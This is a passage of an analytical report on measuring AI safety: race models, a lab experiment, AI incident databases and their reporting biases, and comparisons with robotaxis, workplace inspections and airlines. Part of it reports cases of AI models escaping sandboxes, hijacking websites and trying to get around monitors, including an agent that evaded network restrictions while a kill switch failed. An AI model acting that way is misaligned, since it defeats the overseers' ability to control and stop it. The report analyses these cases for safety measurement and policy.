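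*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studied a similar supply chain and found no backfiring. In its model, a minimum standard for downstream firms either changes nothing, because the market already meets it, or raises total safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the fact that Laufer and colleagues used a simplified cost formula and did not directly model competition among downstream firms or bargaining over fees.

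The order of investment and negotiation probably matters too. In the earlier model, the companies fix their shares before anyone invests, so a developer that does nothing still collects its half. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If it leaves the safety work to its customers, they gain less from the AI and pay less for it. Real contracts combine the two arrangements, since a customer may sign for a year but can switch at renewal.

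Tsoy still finds that the developer may invest too little, because it captures only part of the value its safety work creates for other firms. Very strict rules could also drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic language and bad legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

### What people did in a laboratory race

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, matched them in pairs to race as companies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

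In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds.

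A player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, would explain their choices, and it did not.

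Lowering the maximum from 90 to 60 per cent made Unsafe choices considerably less dangerous, yet people did not make noticeably more of them. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and people in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, may have chosen Unsafe more often. Still, the experiment does not clearly support the idea that people quickly offset a safety gain by taking more risks.

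The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. When the race was level and a participant had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round almost doubled the odds that the participant would play Unsafe next. If developers behave the same way, one company's visible carelessness or restraint could spread to others.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Among people whose last choice had been Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern seems to have disappeared or even reversed among people who had last chosen Unsafe. The rules may also explain why players who were behind took more risks. Only a winner or joint winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had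 little to fear from choosing Unsafe, whereas a struggling AI company can still cause a disaster. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment could not show how people treat a danger they share with their rivals.

### How one developer's effort can spread

A developer that publishes a safety method gives its rivals the benefit too. Suppose a new method removes a fifth of a developer's hazard. If one of three equal developers keeps it private, a total risk of 75 per cent falls to about 73. If all three use it, the risk falls to 67 per cent. It still falls to about 70 if they give back a third of the gain by moving faster. Hirshleifer called this kind of benefit a best shot, because the most successful effort serves everybody. Anthropic's published classifier research is an example, provided that other companies pay to build and run similar filters.

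In Gan's model, if all developers shared every capability finding at once, none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan warns that real publication falls short of this because companies release findings late, keep some private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading the rest. A single company that published its capability work would mainly help the others catch up.

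Customers can spread safety among developers by paying more for it. In Tsoy's model, a developer earns higher fees from safer AI even when it isn't legally responsible for accidents, because the firms that use the AI have fewer costly failures. The more firms it supplies, the more it earns from each improvement. Rivals then have to match the improvement or charge less. This works best for failures that buyers can see and have to pay for, such as a chatbot that invents refund terms. Buyers have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic or an attack on somebody else's network.

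Rules can address those harms, but the right rule depends on how the risks combine. If the weakest safeguard determines the outcome, a minimum standard for everyone reduces risk more than extra effort by the best company. If hazards add up and developers are racing, they can still speed up under a safety standard. Gan estimates that a speed limit that delayed the end of the race by no more than 12 months would lower the risk from 75 to 47 per cent, a bigger reduction than he found from quintupling the safety share. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, because a developer could improve its chance of winning by secretly breaking it.

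## What do records of AI incidents show?

Public databases of AI incidents document many kinds of harm, but they are a poor guide to which developer is safer. They now hold well over a thousand cases, many linked to a named company. In principle, these records could provide a check on theoretical models of races between developers, which rely on assumed numbers. If safety investment works, the developers that invest most in it should have fewer incidents relative to how much their AI systems are used.

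### How a case gets into a database

Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that aviation and nuclear power had long collected records of their failures, while AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody kept a shared record. The AIID covers alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles. Editors review them, merge reports of the same event into one entry, and record who developed the system, who put it to use and who was harmed. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

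The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents by type of risk, cause and severity, based entirely on reports in the AIID. For the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified 10 incidents. They agreed only weakly on severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models met the low standard of matching the experts' final joint ratings at least that closely.

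In an undated edition of *Alleged Developers*, a page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, OpenAI has the largest share of incidents at 14 per cent, followed by Meta at 10 per cent. Those shares cover only incidents since 2015 involving the ten most frequently reported developers. The developer is unknown in almost half of all reported incidents.

A newer study, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), used two language models to identify the organisations that had provided or deployed the systems in 1,901 incidents from public databases. It counts both roles, so a company that only deployed a harmful system is included along with the one that built it. An older list of deployers in the AIID, from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), differs considerably from MIT's figures. Tesla had the most incidents with 39, followed by Facebook with 36, Google with 28 and OpenAI with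 20.

The lists differ partly because they date from different years and partly because they count different roles. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID) quoted in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), says that news reports of scams on Facebook or Instagram implicate Meta, which owns both, but rarely mention which tool the scammers used to make the fake video. Some entries assign roles in surprising ways. The AIID's *OpenAI* page lists the Hugging Face break-in among the incidents that harmed OpenAI. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that in one Meta case the AIID lists the hackers, alongside Meta, as deployers of the system they exploited.

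### Why a raw count misleads

OpenAI's incident count rose sharply in 2023, after the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Use grew so fast that the count would probably have risen even if each conversation had become safer. The AIID has no usage figures, so its data can't show the rate of incidents per conversation.

Researchers can sometimes find a substitute for direct data on how much an AI system is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used California's records of miles driven for driverless cars. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or recordings, it had to estimate how many tools were in use from the stars that programmers give to open-source projects they like on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars don't measure how many fake videos people made with a tool.

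*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, found that usage across the industry grew substantially faster than incidents, which suggests that the incident rate has fallen. But the study had only three yearly data points, and its incident index mixed actual harms with lawsuits and with misuse that companies had blocked. Growth in harmless uses, such as summarising emails, could also lower the rate without any safety work.

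Public data cannot show whether developers that spend more on safety have fewer incidents per unit of exposure, because developers do not publish their safety spending or their exposure in comparable form. The main developers would not tell a newspaper columnist how many safety staff they have.

**Famous developers attract more reports.** An incident reaches the AIID only if someone notices it, someone connects it with AI, a journalist writes about it, and someone submits the article. Suppose each of these four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time for a famous developer and 50 per cent of the time for an obscure one. The database would then contain about 41 of every 100 incidents at the famous developer and 6 of every 100 at the obscure one, so the famous developer would appear more than six times as dangerous even if the two were equally dangerous.

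The share of AI incidents that gets recorded is unknown, but the selection is certainly strong. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media cover, almost always from articles in English, and that journalists favour surprising or controversial cases. Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country or involved a company.

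When incident records don't name the model, it is hard to tell whether one developer's safeguards have displaced misuse to another model. If ChatGPT refuses to help a scammer, who then uses an open-weight model, the victim usually can't tell which model produced the fake voice on the phone. OpenAI's count is one lower than it would have been and the "unknown" count is one higher, but the records don't show that the scammer switched models.

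**Developers that look harder for problems find more of them.** In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources described models that escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites or tried to get around monitors. The total was at least ten times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database.

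Most of the cases were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some were failed attempts. Anthropic and other developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, some of them designed to provoke misbehaviour. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in tests that Anthropic had made impossible to complete without escaping. If something goes wrong in 4 per cent of 500,000 runs, the developer has 20,000 cases to investigate.

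Some incidents happen during a developer's own tests, so a developer that runs no such tests has none of these to report. Anthropic learned of its models' 2026 break-ins only by reviewing old test runs. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI said on 16 September that it would begin investigating and reporting misaligned behaviour, so its published count could rise even if its models did not change. Public databases contain very few incidents from testing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies only 2 per cent of incidents as happening before a system's release.

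Better detection can easily hide a real improvement in safety. Suppose a developer's models misbehave 1,000 times a year and its staff catch 10 per cent of the cases, so it records 100 incidents. The developer then halves the misbehaviour to 500 cases and buys a monitor that catches 60 per cent of them. It now records 300 incidents.

**A count gives every incident the same weight.** The AIID's additions in the summer of 2026 include an AI system that skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona and a deadly American strike on an Iranian school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. The database's page on OpenAI includes both Scarlett Johansson's complaint about a voice that resembled hers and the allegation that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting.

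Entries also vary in how many events they cover. One entry covers more than 8,000 users reportedly banned by mistake from Discord, a chat service. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AIID sometimes groups closely related events under a single title when news coverage treats them as one story. Another database, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, can record a general news narrative as an incident. A developer with ten entries may therefore have done more harm than one with fifty.

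How strong would these biases have to be to account for a difference between developers? *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a measure called the E-value. If one group has *R* times the recorded rate of another, a hidden factor can explain the whole gap only if it raises both the chance of belonging to that group and the chance of a recorded incident by at least

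*R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

Suppose the developers that invest most in safety had twice as many recorded incidents as the rest. To explain the whole difference, a hidden factor would have to raise both the chance of investing heavily in safety and the chance of having a recorded incident by a factor of about 3.4. Fame could plausibly do that, since the best-known developers have the most money for safety work and the most journalists watching them. A twofold difference in the public record is therefore very weak evidence that safety work fails.

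### Safety grades beside incident counts

Because there are no comparable figures on spending, people often turn to published grades. One source is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It graded nine developers on 37 indicators in July 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their scores. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table shows three companies' grades beside two of the counts above.

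| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Share of incidents as developer (MIT, undated) | Incidents as deployer (2025 list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | 14% | 20 |
| Google | C | 10% or less | 28 |
| Meta | D+ | 10% | 36 (Facebook) |

Comparing companies' safety grades with their incident counts provides little evidence about whether safety work prevents incidents. The counts have every problem described above, and they mostly date from before the work that the experts graded. The comparisons also conflict. In MIT's figures, OpenAI has more incidents than Meta despite a better grade, which would suggest that safety work had no effect, but in the older list the company with the worst grade has the most incidents, as would be expected if safety work helped.

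The index mainly measures policies and disclosures, such as whether a developer publishes a safety framework, lets outsiders test its models and protects whistleblowers. It also includes results on safety benchmarks and a judgement of how each company responds to major incidents. The comparison is therefore partly circular, because a badly handled incident both lowers a company's grade and adds to the incident count. None of the 37 indicators measures safety budgets or the rate of harm per user. The experts concluded that companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do.

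Openness probably raises both a developer's safety grade and its count of reported incidents. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, and answering it was one of the indicators. A developer that publishes its failures may earn a better grade for transparency and also give journalists more to report. Good grades and high incident counts could therefore go together even if safety work prevented a great deal of harm.

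### Comparing a developer with itself

Comparing one developer before and after a change is usually more informative than comparing different developers, because its fame and customers stay roughly the same. In late December 2025, an update to xAI's Grok let users turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. In January, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

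Reuters reported in February 2026 that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many sexualised images, but that the chatbot still made them in private. Its reporters had tested the chatbot after xAI announced restrictions, using photographs of themselves and colleagues. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, later in January. The fall from 82 to 67 per cent could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kind of request.

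The restriction therefore seems to have greatly reduced the visible harm but left another route open in the same company's product. The tests show that people could move from the public account to the private chatbot, but not how many did. The tests also don't cover the specialised "nudify" apps made for this purpose.

Even the fall in public images is hard to attribute to the block alone. The subscription rule also cut exposure by shutting out everyone who did not pay, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether. The estimate of 6,700 comes from the peak of a craze, which would probably have faded somewhat without any restriction. Companies tend to act when harm is at its worst, so a before-and-after comparison will often overstate the effect of what they did.

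The AIID has an entry dated 30 January about Grok generating images after users asked it to unredact photographs of women and children in the Jeffrey Epstein files, and another dated April about a Pennsylvania man accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. They suggest that abuse continued in some form, but a handful of entries is too few to show whether the rate fell from thousands of images an hour to hundreds or to none.

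OpenAI has published better numbers on how ChatGPT replies to people in distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was over a million of the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI had just updated its GPT-5 model to handle such conversations better, and it measured the effect on replies about suicide and self-harm in three ways:

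- In actual use, it estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65 per cent less common.
- In an automated test of difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77 to 91 per cent. Unacceptable replies therefore fell from 23 to 9 per cent, a drop of about 61 per cent.
- Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers.

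The three results are similar enough that a real improvement is likely. They also avoid the exposure problem, because OpenAI measured the share of bad replies rather than their number. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines, selected the test conversations and published the results itself. The clinicians also agreed with one another on what counted as a good answer only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Counting bad replies is also different from counting injuries or deaths. Most people who receive a poor answer will not harm themselves because of it, and some who receive a good one will still harm themselves. If the model did most of its damage over weeks of conversation with a few very vulnerable users, the average quality of its replies might improve a lot while the number of deaths barely changed. OpenAI's figures support the claim that the update changed the model's behaviour, but the update's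 effect on people has not been measured.

Incident records would be hard to use to fill that gap, because cases are reported late. A man's suicide attempt in March 2025, which followed conversations with GPT-4o, was not added to the AIID until the summer of 2026. Companies can also be slow to disclose incidents. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency whose statistics portal its agent had entered, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. The months after any safety measure will therefore look safer than they were. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* adopts nowcasting, a method epidemiologists use to correct for delays in disease reports. It estimates how long reports usually take to arrive, then adds the number that are probably still missing.

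### How many incidents a comparison needs

Even perfect records would need enough cases. Suppose a developer's exposure is the same in two periods, and a safety measure changes the incident rate to a fraction *r* of what it was. By a standard approximation, the number of incidents expected in the first period must be at least

*n* = 7.85 × (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)²

The constant, 7.85, comes from the usual standards of a 5 per cent risk of seeing a change where there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If the measure halves the rate, *r* is 0.5 and *n* is 7.85 × 1.5 / 0.25, or about 47 incidents in the first period. The second period would then have about 24.

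| True fall in the incident rate | Incidents needed before | Incidents expected after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 353 | 283 |
| 50% | 47 | 24 |
| 80% | 15 | 3 |

The same arithmetic applies when two developers have equal exposure and one has half the other's incident rate. It assumes that detection stays the same and that incidents happen independently. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together, so they count as one incident.

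These numbers are large compared with the public record. The AIID added 11 incidents involving AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse between May and July 2026, from all companies combined. Even if a single developer had caused all 11, it would take more than a year at that pace to reach 47. The developer would probably release several new models in that time, so the "before" period would not cover one stable product.

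Catastrophes are too rare for a comparison like this. If some kind of catastrophe happened once every ten years, observing 47 of them would take 470 years, and confirming that a safety measure had halved the rate would take roughly another 470.

### What reporting rules would have to collect

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. McGregor notes that the European and Californian rules cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases. Such cases matter most, but they are too rare for the arithmetic above. To learn whether a safety measure works, a regulator would also need:

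- exposure, such as tasks run and users served, for each model and type of work, with tests counted separately from public use;
- the share of activity that the developer monitored, so that better detection does not look like worse behaviour;
- near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not;
- the dates on which each event happened, came to light and reached the regulator;
- the severity of the harm and the number of people affected, on a common scale;
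- the model version and safeguards in use at the time, and what the developer changed afterwards.

Near misses would supply most of the data on how often safeguards fail. One example is OpenAI's accident of 20 September. According to Tom's Hardware, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the agent getting around the network restrictions, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A record that said only "agent contacted an outside chatbot" would omit that monitoring worked but the automatic shutdown failed. With a hundred detailed records from several developers, a regulator could estimate how often each safeguard fails and whether safeguards tend to fail together.

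For misuse, the records would also have to be linked across companies, so that a regulator could match banned accounts and count some of the people who moved from one developer to another. Reports from banks, hospitals and police could cover some victims of people who moved to open-weight models. Wei and Heim point to American pesticide reporting, which draws on farm workers, poison control centres and doctors because no single group sees all the harm.

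Developers have the best information about incidents and good reasons not to share it. McGregor explains that a written account of how a product hurt someone is the evidence a plaintiff's lawyer wants. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, where companies are used to sharing information and the politics are easier. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, is broader. It would define categories ranging from vulnerabilities to catastrophes and create a path to federal reporting.

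*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. This would help a regulator tell whether a model ignored its instructions or its operator forgot to disconnect it from the internet, since these failures call for different investments.

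Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical industries and found that incident reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing offenders, because people who fear a fine stop reporting. American aviation separates the two by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect voluntary reports, and NASA can keep the reporter's name secret. AI might need a mandatory system for serious harm and a protected one for near misses. If a regulator fined developers for every near miss they reported, they would probably report far fewer, and the drop would look like an improvement in safety.

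## What have industries with good accident records found?

Researchers who study driverless cars, workplaces, airlines and hospitals have used counts of incidents, divided by exposure, to look for what makes harm rarer. AI developers rarely publish such data. The main difficulty in each field is separating the effect of safety work from the effects of other differences between companies.

### Driverless cars

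A robotaxi is an AI system whose exposure can be measured in a standard unit, miles driven. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading service in the United States, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways.

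| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The bottom row rests on about 3 Waymo crashes, against about 58 for human drivers.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The human figures come from police records, which Waymo adjusts. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes, and it raises the injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers never report. Without the second adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human one. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper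 by Waymo's own researchers, used this method for the first 56.7 million miles.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, covers crashes up to the end of 2024, by which time Waymo had driven about 50 million miles. The main problem was deciding what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report any physical contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read every incident description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's costly sensors and company name.

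Only 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents passed that test. Based on those 64, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (with a plausible range of 60 to 75 per cent). If the researchers had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4, or 83 per cent higher than the human rate, so whether the cars appear safer than human drivers depends on how a crash is defined.

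The filter depends on the researchers' judgement, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Their decisions also fit other evidence: police were involved in 68 per cent of the incidents they considered clearly reportable and in only 16 per cent of those they rejected.

The choice of human drivers to compare Waymo with matters almost as much. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the human rate at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains less than half of this fivefold gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave extra weight to the busy districts it serves. Waymo's crash rate is 90 per cent below its own benchmark and about 76 per cent below the IIHS one.

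Critics want these comparisons to be matched more closely. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and a sober taxi driver might crash much less often. Waymo says there is no public data on taxi crashes and mileage that would allow that comparison.

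Researchers have checked some other explanations. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than for recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Empty cars explain more, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag comparison gives the same 82 per cent.

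Waymo has driven too few miles to compare its fatal crash rate reliably with that of human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 6 over its 271 million miles. If its true rate were half as high, it would have had about 3, but a fleet no safer than average would have 3 or fewer about 15 per cent of the time by luck.

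Whether Waymo's service reduces the total number of injury crashes depends on how much of its mileage replaces human driving. If its injury-crash rate is 82 per cent below the human rate, 100 Waymo miles bring as many injury crashes as 18 human miles. The total therefore falls if more than 18 of every 100 Waymo miles replace human driving, and rises if fewer do, whatever the size of the fleet. Waymo uses the wrong test when it says that its service could increase total crashes only by raising overall traffic by more than 80 per cent. It probably exceeds the 18-mile threshold easily, although trips that people would otherwise have made by train do not count towards it.

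### Robotaxis without comparable mileage

American companies have to report robotaxi crashes but not the miles their robotaxis drive. The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company provided enough mileage data (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Cruise had 50 crashes that met the researchers' standard and Zoox had 10, but without enough mileage data, we can't tell from these counts which company was safer.

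Tesla's crash data shows how such figures can be interpreted differently. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis that counted 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla says its ordinary customers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles, hence the "4x" in the headline. But many of the robotaxi crashes were trivial. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026), citing the news site Electrek, says the median speed before the crash was 1 mph in 43 Tesla reports.

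Teoh and colleagues judged 22 per cent of incidents across all companies serious enough to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 incidents, the company would have had about 3 such crashes, or one every 260,000 miles, almost the same as the human rate in the IIHS study. The true share may be higher, because the federal government has since stopped requiring reports of the most minor incidents. Three crashes are far too few to establish a rate, but this estimate is enough to show that "four times worse" is not a safe conclusion.

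Tesla makes the opposite mistake in its own safety report. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla claims that no robotaxi injured anyone in 3.1 million miles without an employee on board, and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 collisions with injuries over that distance. But Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital. A similar rule would have removed most of Waymo's crashes too, because Waymo's car was the striking vehicle in only 11 of the IIHS's 64 crashes.

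The mileage is also uncertain. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total might include miles with a human supervisor.

AI developers that start publishing incident rates will face the same disputes over what to count, with a less consistent unit of exposure. A mile on a city street is much the same for a person and a machine, but a "task" can mean summarising an email or running a company's servers for a day. There is also no equivalent of police crash reports for office mistakes such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, so a model's error rate has no obvious human benchmark.

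Waymo's figures also don't show what its safety spending achieved, because they compare its whole product with the human drivers it replaces. Measuring the spending's effect would require a comparison with a Waymo that had spent less. Cruise and Tesla might have served as rough substitutes if they had published comparable mileage data.

### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

California's workplace safety agency could not inspect every business in dangerous industries, so it chose some at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries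 at work.

Without a lottery, such a comparison could easily mislead. Inspectors usually go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so the firms they visit look more dangerous than others, just as AI developers that spend heavily on safety can. Those firms also tend to improve afterwards whatever the inspector does. Suppose a factory averages 5 injuries a year and is inspected after an unlucky year with 8. If it returns to 5 the next year, injuries will have fallen by 38 per cent even if the inspection had no effect. Firms that volunteer for inspections are probably careful already, so they may look safer than others even if inspections don't help.

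Random selection addresses all of these problems. A firm with careful managers, or one that has just had a bad year, is as likely to land in one group as in the other. With hundreds of firms in each group, such differences roughly balance, including those no researcher has thought to measure, and statistical tests can show how large a gap chance alone would leave. In the notation for causes and correlations, the lottery gives *P*(harm | do(inspection)) rather than *P*(harm | inspection).

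The fall in costs makes it less likely that inspected firms just became better at hiding injuries. A firm can conceal a cut finger more easily than an amputation, and concealing small injuries would hardly have changed the total cost. If the estimates for costs and injuries are both right, the average cost per injury fell by about 19 per cent (0.74/0.91 ≈ 0.81), which suggests that inspections also made injuries less severe. However, a few very expensive claims can distort such averages.

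The 9 per cent is also a net effect, so it already includes any risk compensation, the response Peltzman thought he saw in drivers. But a firm could have moved dangerous work to contractors, whose injuries would appear in someone else's records.

Levine and his co-authors detected no harm to jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings at the inspected firms. They could have missed a small loss, but Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports that these firms did slightly better than the others on survival, payroll and sales. The researchers estimated that similar inspections nationwide would save about $6 billion.

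An inspection is outside pressure backed by fines, so the experiment does not show what a firm gains from each dollar it chooses to spend on safety. It also covered only California. The same three researchers later studied a federal programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funded the work. They reported in 2023 that an inspection under that programme prevented about 9 per cent of serious injuries over the following five years, which suggests that the California result was not due to chance.

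This experiment would be hard to repeat on AI developers. California had thousands of workplaces to choose from, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. By the approximation used earlier for AI incidents, detecting a 9 per cent effect would also take about 1,850 incidents in the uninspected group, more than the 1,600 in MIT's tracker for all companies and all years. A regulator could randomly choose which to audit among the many firms that build products on AI models, or among a developer's internal projects, and count near misses as well as accidents. This would measure the effect of audits on common failures, but not on catastrophes.

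### Airlines under financial pressure

The evidence from airlines is weaker because profits are not randomly assigned. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. This is consistent with airlines putting off maintenance or training their crews less when they are short of money.

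The main objection is that good management may produce both profits and safety, in which case giving a badly run airline more money would not make it safer. Accidents can also reduce profits, because an airline that has a crash loses passengers and has to pay for repairs. Comparing one year's profits with the next year's accidents reduces this second problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of money from the effect of good management. Profit is also only an indirect measure of safety spending.

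Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal reported in 2004 that airlines with better bond ratings had fewer mishaps, which supports Rose. But Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied data on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and, according to BYU, found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target. Each 10 per cent of distance from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident.

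Madsen's result suggests that the danger is greatest when managers are close enough to a target that a small saving on safety might determine whether they reach it. An airline far above its target does not need the saving, and one far below would miss the target anyway. Rose's and Madsen's results agree for airlines that are doing well but conflict for those in deep financial trouble. The two studies cover different periods and measure finances differently, so neither refutes the other.

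Economists became interested in airline safety partly because the United States stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978. According to a review by Rose, many people worried that the industry's good safety record had depended on those controls, which had kept airlines from competing on price. Accident rates kept falling anyway. This suggests that competition does not have to make an industry more dangerous, but the government still certified aircraft, licensed pilots and inspected maintenance.

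That legal minimum makes it hard to apply the airline results to AI. A struggling airline could cut only the safety measures that went beyond it, and Rose still found a difference. AI developers have far fewer binding requirements, so they can cut more. If Madsen is right, the main concern is a developer that is slightly behind on a launch date or a revenue target. No one has tested this on AI companies, and there may be too few of them to do so.

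### Security systems in hospitals

Hospital data breaches are the closest comparison to AI misuse, because some of the people who cause them adapt to the defences. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 for *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* and recorded 938 data breaches, or about one a year for every 48 hospitals. They expected hospitals with more security systems to have fewer breaches.

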